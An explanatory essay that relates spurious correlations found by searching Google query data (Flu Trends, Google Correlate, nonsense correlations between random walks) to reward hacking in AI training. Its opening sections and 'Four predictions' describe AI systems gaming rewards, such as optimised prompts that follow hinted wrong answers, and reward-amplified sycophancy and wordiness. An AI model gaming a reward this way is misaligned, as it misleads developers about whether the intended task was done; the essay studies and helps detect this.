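# Spurious correlations in search-query data and what they predict about reward hacking

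## What is being compared, and what would count as the lesson carrying over?

A spurious correlation is a statistical match between two quantities that have no direct connection. Such matches are easy to find when someone searches a large body of data for anything that tracks a given series of numbers. Reward hacking occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system scores well on a reward or test without achieving what its developers meant that reward or test to measure. It also results from a search, which covers a model's possible behaviours and favours those with high scores. Statisticians have studied the errors of searches through data for most of a century and have developed corrections for them. How much of that knowledge applies to reward hacking depends on why the selected behaviour scored well.

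### Two searches for a high score

Suppose a health office wants to know how many people have the flu this week. Doctors' reports take a week or two to arrive, while counts of web searches take about a day. The number of flu cases is the *target*, what we want to predict or achieve. The frequency of a query such as "flu symptoms" is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the target. To find a good proxy, the office could compare the weekly frequency of millions of queries with past flu counts and keep the best matches, which is roughly how Google built its Flu Trends service.

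Every query in such a search is a *candidate*. The office scores the candidates and picks a winner using a set of past weeks, the *selection set*. Later weeks that were not used in the choice are a *held-out set*. The score is usually a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that two series rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

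A search over the behaviours of an AI model has similar parts. The developers want, say, correct programs or honest advice. They cannot check millions of outputs by hand, so they build a reward, a number that software tests or a second model assign to each output, and search for behaviour that raises it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran such a search with GEPA, a program that improves a language model's written instructions, or prompt. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts. In each round it runs the model with one of them on a small batch of tasks, then passes the outputs and rewards to another language model, which writes a revised prompt. If the revision gets a higher reward on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a set of validation tasks and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA selects the prompt with the highest average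 validation reward. The validation tasks are therefore part of the selection set, so Biddulph and Carroll measured hacking on separate test tasks.

| Search over queries | Search over model behaviours |
|---|---|
| A query | A candidate behaviour: a prompt, an output or a change to the model |
| The series of flu cases | The target: what the developers want |
| The top correlation | The winning score |
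| Later weeks | Held-out items |

The rows match less closely than they appear to. The health office can observe its target, because it has past flu counts and gets a new one each week to check a query against. Developers mostly cannot observe theirs, and when they test a winning prompt on held-out items, they usually score it with the same reward that selected it. The candidates also differ, because the queries existed before anyone searched through them for ones that tracked flu, whereas GEPA writes new prompts based on how earlier ones scored. A trick that raises the reward slightly can therefore develop into one that raises it a lot.

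### False positives

To judge an apparent match, statisticians ask how often chance alone would produce it. They start with a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is nothing to find, for instance that a query has no relation to flu. The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is called a *false positive*, and at this threshold a single test of a true null hypothesis produces one about one time in twenty.

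Repeated testing changes the odds. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, work through a comparison of twenty genes between patients and healthy people. If no gene differs, each test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, and twenty independent tests all avoid one with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The probability of at least one false positive is the remainder:

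1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

When there are no real effects, twenty tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, and a hundred tests have a chance above 99%. Madan (2016), in *Multiple statistical tests*, illustrates this with a twenty-sided die. A given face is unlikely to come up on one roll but likely to come up at least once in twenty. These figures assume that the tests are independent. Searches for "flu symptoms" and "symptoms of flu" rise and fall together, so two tests on them tend to err together and amount to fewer than two separate chances of a mistake.

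### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare policies, which are rules for how a system acts. A proxy reward and a true reward are "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally, no such reversal is possible, even though it gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen.

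Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones or ones that rank every policy as the true reward does. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if a harmful switch exists, even though a given search may never find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead uses the term reward hacking only when the policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than an existing base policy.

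Both definitions use expected rewards, which are averages over all possible outcomes. Luck can inflate a prompt's score on sixteen questions even when the scorer is perfect, but this isn't reward hacking under either definition because the luck averages out.

The broader name for trouble with proxies is Goodhart's law, often put as the rule that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide it into four variants. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), the announcement of their work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates each with height as a proxy for skill at basketball:

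- Regressional: choosing by a proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and target, so a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, who may be much shorter.
- Extremal: a relation that held for ordinary values of the proxy may fail at extreme ones, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: acting on one of two correlated things need not move the other, so taking up basketball will not make anyone taller.
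- Adversarial: people with aims of their own adapt to the proxy, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

The regressional variant looks most like the statisticians' problem. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the target plus random noise, so a candidate with a very high proxy value tends to have a lot of noise in that value. Whether a second measurement would reveal the noise depends on its source. If height is the proxy for basketball ability and somebody misread the tape, a second reading of the tallest candidate's height will probably be lower. If the noise is instead the part of height unrelated to basketball ability, the second reading will agree with the first and be just as misleading.

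### Three reasons a proxy misleads

A *chance correlation* appears in one sample but not in fresh data. Vigen's website *Spurious correlations* collects such pairs. In one, the biomass power generated in Serbia closely tracks Google searches for "i am dizzy" from 2012 to 2021. It is hard to rule out a hidden link between two real series. *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data* (2023) makes this point about another of Vigen's pairs, spending on pets and spending on alcohol, since loneliness might influence both. Its experiments therefore match search queries with random numbers, which share no causes with the queries.

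A *shared-cause correlation* is real and repeatable but arises because something else drives both quantities. *Inferring and Explaining* quotes Nate Silver's example of ice cream sales and forest fires, which both rise in the summer heat. Ice cream sales can help to predict fires for as long as hot weather drives both, but banning ice cream would not prevent any fires.

A *scorer fault* is a repeatable error in the proxy itself. For example, a teacher might give longer essays higher marks whatever they contain. Marking new essays would not correct the error, and pupils who noticed it would pad their work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness and sycophancy (agreeing with users to win their approval) among the traits that training amplifies because rewards favour them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*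 (2026) treats such a reward as a mixture of a true component and a spurious feature, and shows that the spurious feature can dominate the choice of outputs as optimisation becomes more aggressive.

Statistical theory covers both chance and scorer faults, which is one reason they are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model, meaning one that is wrong in form as well as noisy. It also compares reward hacking to selective inference, the study of conclusions people draw after using the data to choose what to look at.

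### Optimisers and auditors

An *optimiser* searches for high scores. Reinforcement learning trains a model by adjusting its parameters to make outputs that earn reward more likely. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Prompt optimisers such as GEPA change only the model's instructions.

An *auditor* searches for behaviours that reveal a problem. The auditor's candidates are hypotheses, such as "this model flatters users who trust it", or individual outputs that might need flagging. Biddulph and Carroll used a language model as the auditor, to read each optimised prompt and report whether it described a hack.

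Chance can lead an optimiser to adopt a change that does not help, or an auditor to accuse a sound model. An auditor who tests twenty independent hypotheses about a faultless model, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, the same as the researcher with twenty genes. A fault in the scorer, by contrast, is what an auditor of rewards hopes to find. The auditor's tools can also be faulty. The language models that Biddulph and Carroll used to detect hacks and descriptions of hacks agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels.

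### Four predictions

If searches over AI systems mislead in the same way as searches through random data, four things should follow. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) provides much of the arithmetic. It studies systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores better. Its central quantity is the *overstatement* of a gain, which is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on the held-out set.

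The best score should rise with the number of candidates even when none is better than the rest. If each prompt would answer exactly half of all possible questions correctly, and each is scored on 16 questions, a single score has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If the errors are also independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the best of 4 candidates will score about 63% on average (1.03 standard deviations above the true value), and the best of 16 about 72% (1.77 above). Hu and Tang's candidates share part of their error because they are scored on the same questions and compared with the same incumbent, and Hu and Tang's model allows for that.

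A larger selection set should shrink the overstatement. Random error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so using 256 questions instead of 16 cuts it to a quarter. The best of 4 equally good prompts would then appear to get about 53% right.

Even an unchanged system should show apparent gains when it is tested again. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer the same 200 mathematics problems twice, with no training in between. When single answers were compared, the model seemed to have learned 6 problems and lost 9. They call for every claim of improvement to be accompanied by a *measured null*, which is the result of running the whole procedure on a case where there is no improvement to find.

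Finally, fresh data should remove the excess. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items never used for selection. They found that this removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

This last prediction can fail under reward hacking. In one of Biddulph and Carroll's settings, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and on those questions the reward paid for the hinted answer. A prompt that tells the model to follow the hints will also be rewarded on questions that were not used to select it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) proved that a similar failure occurs outside AI training, where separate evaluation data can fail to remove false gains if the model that predicts outcomes is biased. They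 also simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no method could beat random assignment, and a standard evaluation based on a predictive model still showed employment gains of around 60%.

With all scores on one scale, the winner's total error splits into two parts:

selection score − target value = (selection score − held-out score) + (held-out score − target value)

The first bracket is due to chance, on average, and testing on fresh items reveals it. The second bracket is the scorer's consistent error, which does not change when more items of the same kind are scored in the same way. A drop on later data does not prove that chance was at work, because the world may have changed, as search habits do from one winter to the next. But if a winner keeps its high score on fresh items of the same kind and still fails at the target, the fourth prediction has failed, and the parallel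 with chance correlation does not extend to that case.

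## How well do search queries match random numbers?

In May 2011 Google released Google Correlate, a free tool that let anyone run the health office's search. It took a series of numbers and returned the search queries whose popularity matched the series best. Google (2011) described it as "like Google Trends but in reverse". Google Trends, an older service, starts with a query and shows how its popularity has changed.

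Google Correlate users could upload either a weekly series or one number for each US state. The tool then searched millions of queries for the highest correlations, a search that took less than 200 milliseconds according to *Nearest Neighbor Search in Google Correlate* (Vanderkam and Schonberger, 2013). Earlier researchers had mostly chosen queries they already expected to be relevant. *Google Correlate Whitepaper* (Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues, 2011) presented a method that needed no such prior knowledge and used it to model flu and home refinancing in the United States.

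Many of the matches made sense. Mohebbi (2012), *Google Correlate expands to 49 additional countries*, gives the example of medical data on nosebleeds, which matched searches for "bloody snot" as well as searches about dry skin and static electricity. Mohebbi hoped researchers would use the tool to generate hypotheses.

Google Correlate also found matches for random data. In July 2011 a blogger uploaded 30 random walks, series that move up or down by a random amount at each step. Speaking Statistically's *Google Correlate Certainly Does Not Imply Causation* reports that the tool found queries with correlations above 0.6 for each walk.

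### Random targets

Earlier, Vigen collected real examples of spurious correlations, such as *Maizey Habla Español*, which pairs genetically modified corn in Nebraska with searches for "learn spanish", but did not work out how often such matches should occur. Calude and Longo (2016) proved in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that, for any given type of correlation, every database above a certain size contains it, even one filled by tossing coins. Their proof uses Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that any large enough structure must contain. It does not show how strong a correlation to expect from a real database of a given size.

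Jesse Richman and Ryan Roberts measured this for search data in *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data*. They generated about 500 random variables from each of six distributions and uploaded them to Google Correlate shortly before Google discontinued it. Four of the distributions gave a number for each of the 50 states:

- Uniform: all values within a range are equally likely.
- Normal: values follow a bell curve.
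- Gamma (1, 1): most values are small and a few are large.
- Spatially correlated: each state gets a uniform value, which is then blended twice with the average of its neighbours.

The other two gave about 630 weekly values, starting in January 2004. The first was a random walk. The second was a "mean-reverting" series, which keeps returning to its average because each value is the sum of 53 normal draws and a new draw replaces the oldest every week.

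These numbers were random, so they shared no causes with people's searches, and every match was due to chance. The spatially correlated variables are a slight exception, since they contain some information about which states border each other. Richman and Roberts defend including them by arguing that most real data about states probably have a similar pattern.

The results varied a great deal between distributions:

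| Distribution | Variables with a match above 0.6 | Average best match | Highest match | 95th percentile of best matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (50 states) | 22% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Gamma (50 states) | 97% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Random walk (630 weeks) | 99% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Google Correlate did not show correlations below 0.6, so the average for uniform variables covers only the 22% that had a visible match. Normal variables did about as badly as uniform ones. Fewer than a third had a match, and the 95th percentile of their correlations was 0.66. Of the spatially correlated variables, 68% had a match.

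One gamma variable correlated at 0.82 with searches for "jordan webb", and one random walk closely followed searches for "liking". For another walk, the tool returned 90 queries, many of them about pregnancy, with correlations of at least 0.935.

The last column of the table can serve as a significance threshold. If a real series behaves like a random walk, a correlation of 0.96 with a query is not significant at the 5% level, because more than one in twenty random walks would match some query at least that well. Any correlation above about 0.08 would pass a textbook test that treated the 630 weeks as independent and ignored the search through millions of queries.

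To see how much of this was due to search data, Richman and Roberts also correlated their random variables with each other, using a million pairs for each combination of distributions. The highest correlation ranged from 0.64 for normal variables to 0.98 for random walks. Random walks therefore match other things easily, whether or not those are search queries. They drift in one direction for long stretches, so 630 weekly values may contain only a handful of separate movements, and any query that shares those movements will fit well. Gamma variables probably match easily because a few states have very large values, so a query only has to be popular in those states to get a high correlation.

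These thresholds do not transfer directly to other data. Flu cases, for example, rise every winter, while a random walk has no seasonal pattern. Richman and Roberts tested only six distributions, and they note that a gamma distribution with other parameters might give different results. The cut-off at 0.6 also hides most of the best matches for uniform and normal variables. The tool no longer exists, so nobody can fill these gaps by rerunning the search.

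### Comparing real matches with random ones

While Google Correlate was running, researchers could use random targets to test a real finding. For *Quantifying the Search Behaviour of Different Demographics Using Google Correlate*, Letchford, Preis and Moat (2016) uploaded birth rates and infant mortality rates for the US states. People searched more for phrases such as "pregnancy workout" in states with higher birth rates, and more for phrases such as "older cats" in states with lower birth rates.

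Letchford and colleagues tested whether chance could produce correlations this strong by generating 1,000 random maps of the United States in which nearby states tended to have similar values. They submitted each map to Google Correlate and recorded the correlations of its best matches. They then compared the top real match with the top random matches, the second with the second, and so on. Google Correlate compared the random maps with the same millions of queries as the real data, so the random results measure how strong a correlation the whole search can produce by chance.

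Of the 62 queries most strongly related to birth rates, all but "baby car seat" (p = 0.051) passed at the 5% level. Queries that were more common where infant mortality was high also passed, and these were mostly about loans, credit and sexually transmitted diseases. Queries that were more common where infant mortality was low, such as "red cabbage salad" and "simple frosting", did not pass.

That last list still looked meaningful. When Letchford and colleagues asked people online to name its main topic in one word, 48% answered "food". The random walk that matched pregnancy searches also suggests that a common theme is weak evidence against chance. Queries about one subject tend to rise and fall together, so a series that matches one by accident will often match many.

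Richman and Roberts doubt that this test preserved the spatial pattern of the real data, but Letchford and colleagues did make the link between two states weaker the more borders lay between them. They also assumed a normal distribution, which may be a bigger weakness. In Richman and Roberts's experiment, skewed gamma variables had much stronger chance matches than normal ones, so if birth or death rates are skewed, the random maps would underestimate how strong a chance match can be.

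Even a sound test of this kind rules out only chance, so two correlated trends may still share a cause. Letchford and colleagues point out that poor education and low wages might raise infant mortality and also lead people to search for loans.

### Placebo keywords

Preis and Moat had made a bolder claim in 2013, with H. Eugene Stanley. According to Warwick Business School, where Preis worked, they found that changes in the number of certain searches could give early warning of stock market movements. They tested 98 search terms on data from 2004 to 2011. When searches for a term rose above their recent average, the simulated strategy sold the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, for a week. When searches fell, it bought the index. The best term was "debt". Trading on it would have earned 326%, compared with 16% for buying the index in 2004 and holding it, the news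 agency AFP reported in *Google Trends foretells stock movements, study reports* (2013).

In *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013) ran nearly the same strategy on keywords unrelated to finance: 200 ailments, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, all known before 2004. They judged each keyword by its t-statistic, the average return divided by the uncertainty in that average. A worthless strategy has a t-statistic between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases.

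The ailment with the highest t-statistic was bone cancer, at 2.4. The highest-scoring car was the Shelby GT 500, also at 2.4, and the highest-scoring arcade game was *Moon Patrol*, at 2.7. The top terms from the original finance list, "investment" and "Nasdaq", reached only 2.0. "Debt" was no longer among the top three, although Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed had made only small changes to the set-up, such as using a different stock index.

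In the original study, "debt" had a t-statistic of 2.3 and "color" had 2.2. If all 98 terms were independent and had no predictive value, at least one would reach 2.3 about 65% of the time. "Debt" attracted attention because it had a plausible explanation, which "color" lacked.

Checking whether a result survived a change of settings did not distinguish lucky keywords from predictive ones either. When Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed varied the number of weeks in the moving average, *Moon Patrol* was more robust than "debt". When they ran the four sets of keywords through a more sophisticated trading simulator, none helped it to predict the index significantly.

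The finance list also gave the simulated trader of 2004 the benefit of hindsight about which words would matter. Preis and colleagues had found keywords with Google Sets, a service that suggested words related to the ones a user entered. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2014), in *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?*, pointed out that the service could not show which words had been related to finance in 2004. Testing more weeks from the same period would not remove this advantage.

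The keyword list performed less well on later data. In the same 2014 paper, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed averaged the strategy over all the finance keywords and over moving averages of 1 to 100 weeks. The combined return was slightly positive, with a t-statistic of 0.37, and it was flat from 2011 onwards. Science News' *Web searches for money words anticipate market moves* reported Preis's warning that the signal might stop working if many people learned of it. But publicity cannot explain the flat returns, because they began about two years before the study came out.

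The placebo test left open the possibility that search data can help predict markets. In their 2013 paper, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed reported that other keywords, applied to suitable assets, gave consistent profits. In the 2014 paper, a strategy that used searches for company names and stock symbols to trade shares in 100 large US companies earned 0.183% a week after costs (t-statistic 2.93). The same simulator earned 0.169% a week from past prices alone and 0.171% from past prices and search data together. Search data seemed to predict returns about as well as past prices did, but combining the two did not seem to improve the predictions. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because it relied on computing power that traders did not have for most of the period.

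Useful keywords may also go out of date quickly. Zhong and Raghib (2019), in *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, simulated a strategy that used Google Correlate to pick new search terms for each trade, and it returned 499% between 2008 and 2017. The strategy tended to select specific financial terms, such as the name of a bank, which were valid for a shorter time. However, the simulation used past prices, and its result cannot show how many other versions of the strategy its designers might have tried.

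### The same query on different days

Google Trends adds randomness of its own because it estimates a query's popularity from a random sample of searches. Someone who requests the same data on two different days will get two different series. Most researchers download the data once and treat the numbers as exact.

Ale, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Samples Shape Significance*, took 91 estimates from 24 papers in leading economics journals, downloaded the data for each paper's search queries again on 40 different days, and repeated the original analysis with every download. The new t-statistics were smaller than the published ones 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the original downloads had been typical. The t-statistics fell by 31% on average, and the share of significant results dropped from 85% to 55%. The effect changed direction in 9% of cases.

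In 11 of the 24 papers, every result stayed significant in every repetition. Losses were larger in papers with many estimates, and t-statistics fell by an average of 12% when each paper is weighted equally.

Ale and colleagues attribute the pattern to selection. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so a download that happens to strengthen a result is more likely to appear in a published paper. The t-statistics fell further in papers whose queries gave less consistent data, and in papers that involved more choices about handling the data, such as combining several queries. These associations are rough because the sample had only 24 papers. Changes at Google could also explain some of the fall, since Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed had noted years earlier that the company kept revising its figures and had changed their format in 2012.

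Downloading the search data again tests only whether a match came from sampling error, because the new sample of searches covers the same weeks. The random walk that followed searches for "liking" would probably match a second sample almost as well, since the coincidence is in how often people actually searched for that word from 2004 onwards. To show that the query could not predict the walk's next step, someone would need to extend both series into later weeks.

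## How strong a correlation should chance alone produce?

While Google Correlate existed, researchers could upload random targets to find how strong a correlation chance alone would produce. For simple data, a short calculation from the number of candidate queries and the number of observations gives a similar figure. The calculation works fairly well for random values in 50 states but fails badly for weekly series that drift.

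### The best of many candidates

Take one candidate and an unrelated target, each with n independent observations. Their correlation r will rarely be exactly 0. It varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.14 for 50 states. Because r cannot go beyond −1 or 1, its distribution is not quite a bell curve, and the difference matters most for extreme values. A transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher corrects for this by stretching the scale near both ends:

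z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If the candidate and target are unrelated, z is close to normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3).

Now suppose there are M independent candidates. Let x be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability 1/M. On average, one of the M candidates will exceed x, so the best candidate usually lands near it. For ten million candidates, x is 5.20. Dividing by √(n − 3) puts this on Fisher's scale, and the hyperbolic tangent function, tanh, converts it back to a correlation:

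best r ≈ tanh(x / √(n − 3))

With 50 states, 5.20/√47 is about 0.76, and tanh(0.76) is about 0.64.

A rougher version needs no statistical tables. The probability that a normal variable exceeds x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/M gives x ≈ √(2 ln M). For small values, tanh changes almost nothing, and n − 3 is close to n. The result is

best r ≈ √(2 ln M / n)

The threshold depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it rises slowly as a search grows. With 50 states, going from ten million to a hundred million candidates raises Fisher's estimate from 0.64 to 0.67. With ten million candidates, having 200 observations instead of 50 would lower the estimate from 0.64 to 0.35.

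If the target's values are independent draws from a normal distribution, the exact answer is also available, because r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)) then follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The three methods compare as follows:

| Candidates | Observations | Rough rule | Fisher | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 million | 20 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
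| 10 million | 50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 10 million | 630 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The rough rule always gives too high a correlation here, and for 20 observations it gives 1.27, which is impossible. The rule is reasonable only when 2 ln M is a small fraction of n. For ten million candidates, 2 ln M is about 32, which is small compared with 630 observations but not with 50.

### The effective number of candidates

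*Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data* uses ten million as a round number to illustrate a search of this size. The calculated correlation of 0.64 to 0.66 is close to the 95th percentile of Google Correlate's matches for random state data, which was 0.64 for uniform targets and 0.66 for normal ones.

The agreement is worse for typical targets. A normally distributed target and an unrelated query have about a 2 in a million chance of correlating above 0.6 across 50 states. With ten million independent queries, every target should have had about 20 such matches, but only 22% of the uniform targets and fewer than a third of the normal ones had any.

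These shares imply an *effective number* of candidates, the number of independent candidates that would produce matches equally often. If each candidate passes 0.6 with probability q, at least one of M passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^M. Setting this to 22% gives M ≈ 120,000, and setting it to one third gives M ≈ 200,000. Fisher's approximation makes q about half as large, which raises the range to 250,000 to 400,000. Under either estimate of q, the millions of queries were equivalent to at most a few hundred thousand independent candidates.

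Most of the gap probably arises because the queries aren't independent. Near-duplicates such as "flu symptoms" and "symptoms of flu" have similar correlations with a random target, and so do queries on different subjects if they are popular in the same regions. GEPA's successive revisions of a prompt aren't independent either.

The effective number of candidates also depends on the threshold. Two queries that correlate at 0.8 will often pass a low threshold together but seldom a very high one, so they count more nearly as two separate candidates as the threshold rises.

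Because of the logarithm, even a large overlap changes the threshold only modestly. With an effective number of 120,000, the typical best match would be about 0.57, just below the lowest correlation Google Correlate would show. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) reports a similar result from simulated searches through 1,000 candidates. Making 500 of them correlate with one another at 0.8 did not change the distribution of the best match very much.

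### Series that drift

With 630 independent weeks and ten million candidate queries, chance alone should produce a best correlation of about 0.21. The random walks that Richman and Roberts uploaded had best correlations averaging 0.87. Reaching 0.87 by chance with 630 independent weeks would take more than 10^190 candidates, so the number of queries cannot explain the result.

The problem is much older than search engines. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911 and found a correlation of 0.95. He thought it was meaningless, even though the usual formula put it more than six standard errors from zero, with odds of many millions to one against chance.

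The usual formula assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. Both of Yule's series mostly fell over the period, so a high value one year was usually followed by a high value the next. To show the effect, Yule took two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 if both move in the same direction and close to −1 if they move in opposite directions.

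Random walks have a milder form of the same tendency. Yule calculated that if the first of ten values in a random walk is 1 unit above the sample's average, the later values tend to fall steadily, ending 0.58 below the average. With ten independent values, a high first value would produce no such slope. Two sloping series will correlate, positively or negatively, even if they are unrelated.

In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and used a standard test at the 5% level to check each pair for a relationship. The test found one about three-quarters of the time. They estimated that a researcher would need a t-statistic of about 11.2, instead of 2, to bring the error rate down to 5%. When they used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, the test found a relationship in 96% of simulations.

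For series that are only moderately persistent, a correction is available. If φ is the correlation between neighbouring values in one series and φ* is the same for the other, a formula that Granger and Newbold quote from Kendall puts the variance of r at about

(1/n) × (1 + φφ*) / (1 − φφ*)

If both series have a week-to-week autocorrelation of 0.9, the variance of their sample correlation is 9.5 times as large as for independent data, and 630 weeks carry about as much information as 66 independent observations. The best of ten million candidates would then reach a correlation of nearly 0.6 by chance. The formula fails for a random walk, because φ = 1 makes its denominator zero.

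### Why more weeks do not help

A longer record does not remove spurious correlations between random walks. Yule believed that the correlation between marriages and deaths would disappear over a much longer period. Correlations between sine waves do disappear this way, because a long enough record covers many cycles, but a random walk has no cycles.

Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, explain this with a scaling argument. Compressing a long random walk's time axis to a standard length and dividing its height by the square root of the original length gives a curve with practically the same statistical properties as a short walk rescaled the same way. Rescaling either axis does not change a correlation, so its distribution is also practically the same for long and short walks.

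That distribution is very wide. In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner calculated that the correlation between the continuous versions of two independent random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. In their simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. Even someone who chose a single query in advance would therefore need a correlation above 0.83 to rule out chance at the 5% level, and searching through millions of queries raises that threshold further.

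The textbook threshold falls with sample size, so a longer record makes the ordinary test worse. Xie and Zhu proved that the usual tests for Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations reject the independence of two independent random walks with probability approaching 1 as n grows. For 2,000 observations, the Spearman test rejects independence when the correlation exceeds 0.044, but the correlation between independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.47.

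Collecting more weeks of data does help when both series keep returning to an average. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) describes results for two such series, in which the correlation, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. The spread of the unscaled correlation shrinks as the record grows, so large correlations become less likely to arise by chance.

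Later data can show that a particular match was due to chance, even for random walks. Suppose a query correlates with a random walk at 0.87 over 630 weeks. The walk's future steps are independent of its past, so its correlation with the query over the next 630 weeks is as likely to be negative as positive. But a new search over all 1,260 weeks would probably find other queries that fit about as well as the first, so the extra weeks are more useful as a held-out set than as part of the selection set.

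Another remedy is to compare changes from week to week instead of levels. When Granger and Newbold did this with their random walks, the test falsely detected a relationship in 2% to 10% of simulations, roughly as often as it should. They also cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money supply. Its adjusted R² (the share of variation explained, with a penalty for extra predictors) fell from 0.99 for levels to −0.03 for changes. They did not consider this a complete remedy. For series made of a random walk plus noise, the test on changes was still wrong about twice as often as it should have been.

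### A few extreme states

The gamma targets had no time dimension, yet their best matches had an average correlation of 0.71 across 50 states because of the shape of the gamma distribution.

A correlation weights each state by its distance from the average, so a state far from the average can dominate it. Suppose one state has a value of 8 while the other 49 average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A query that is popular in that state and equally rare everywhere else will correlate with the target at about 0.70, although it contains no information about the other 49 states. About one gamma target in sixty has a value that large.

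More often, several states share the effect. In a typical gamma target, the three largest values are about 4.5, 3.5 and 3.0, against an average of 1. These three states account for nearly half of the total squared distance from the average. A query that matched their values and was flat elsewhere would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the target. Matching the top three states would yield only about 0.5 for a normal target and 0.4 for a uniform one, because their largest values are less extreme. The correlations found with Google Correlate follow the same order, although nobody has checked how many of the matching queries were concentrated in a few states.

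Replacing the values with ranks limits the largest state's influence on the correlation, since that state then counts as only one place above the next. Ranking helps little with random walks, however. Spearman's correlation, which uses ranks, has a standard deviation of 0.47 between independent walks, barely below the 0.49 of the ordinary correlation.

### When a search combines candidates

Many searches also combine candidates, as when a forecaster adds several queries together to predict flu. Fan, Shao and Zhou studied the largest correlation that chance can produce when someone picks the best s candidates out of M and gives each the best possible weight. When s = 1, this is the search for a single best match.

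For that case, they give a limiting distribution under the assumption that the candidates are independent. If R is the largest correlation, ignoring its sign, then

P(nR² − 2 ln M + ln ln M ≤ t) → exp(−e^(−t/2) / √π)

The rough rule keeps only nR² ≈ 2 ln M. The next term, ln ln M, lowers the estimate, and the right-hand side describes how much the best match varies from one target to the next. For 50 states and ten million candidates, the median of this distribution is still about 0.76, well above the exact figure, because the limit requires ln M to be small compared with a low power of n, and 50 observations are far too few to meet that condition.

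Fan and colleagues also require distributions with thin tails. They note that when the number of candidates is very large relative to n, even the typical size of the best match depends on how quickly the tails shrink. The gamma distribution in the search experiment has heavier tails than their theorem allows.

The correlation that chance alone can produce rises quickly as more candidates are combined. Fan and colleagues analysed the activity of one gene in 90 people, using 47,292 other measurements of gene activity as candidates. They used a standard method to select 25 of these, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. By Fisher's formula, the best single candidate would reach only about 0.41 by chance, but there are about 18 trillion ways to choose three candidates and many more to choose 25.

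Fan and colleagues estimated what chance would produce for each number of candidates:

| Candidates combined | Correlation found | Median under chance | Exceeded by chance 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
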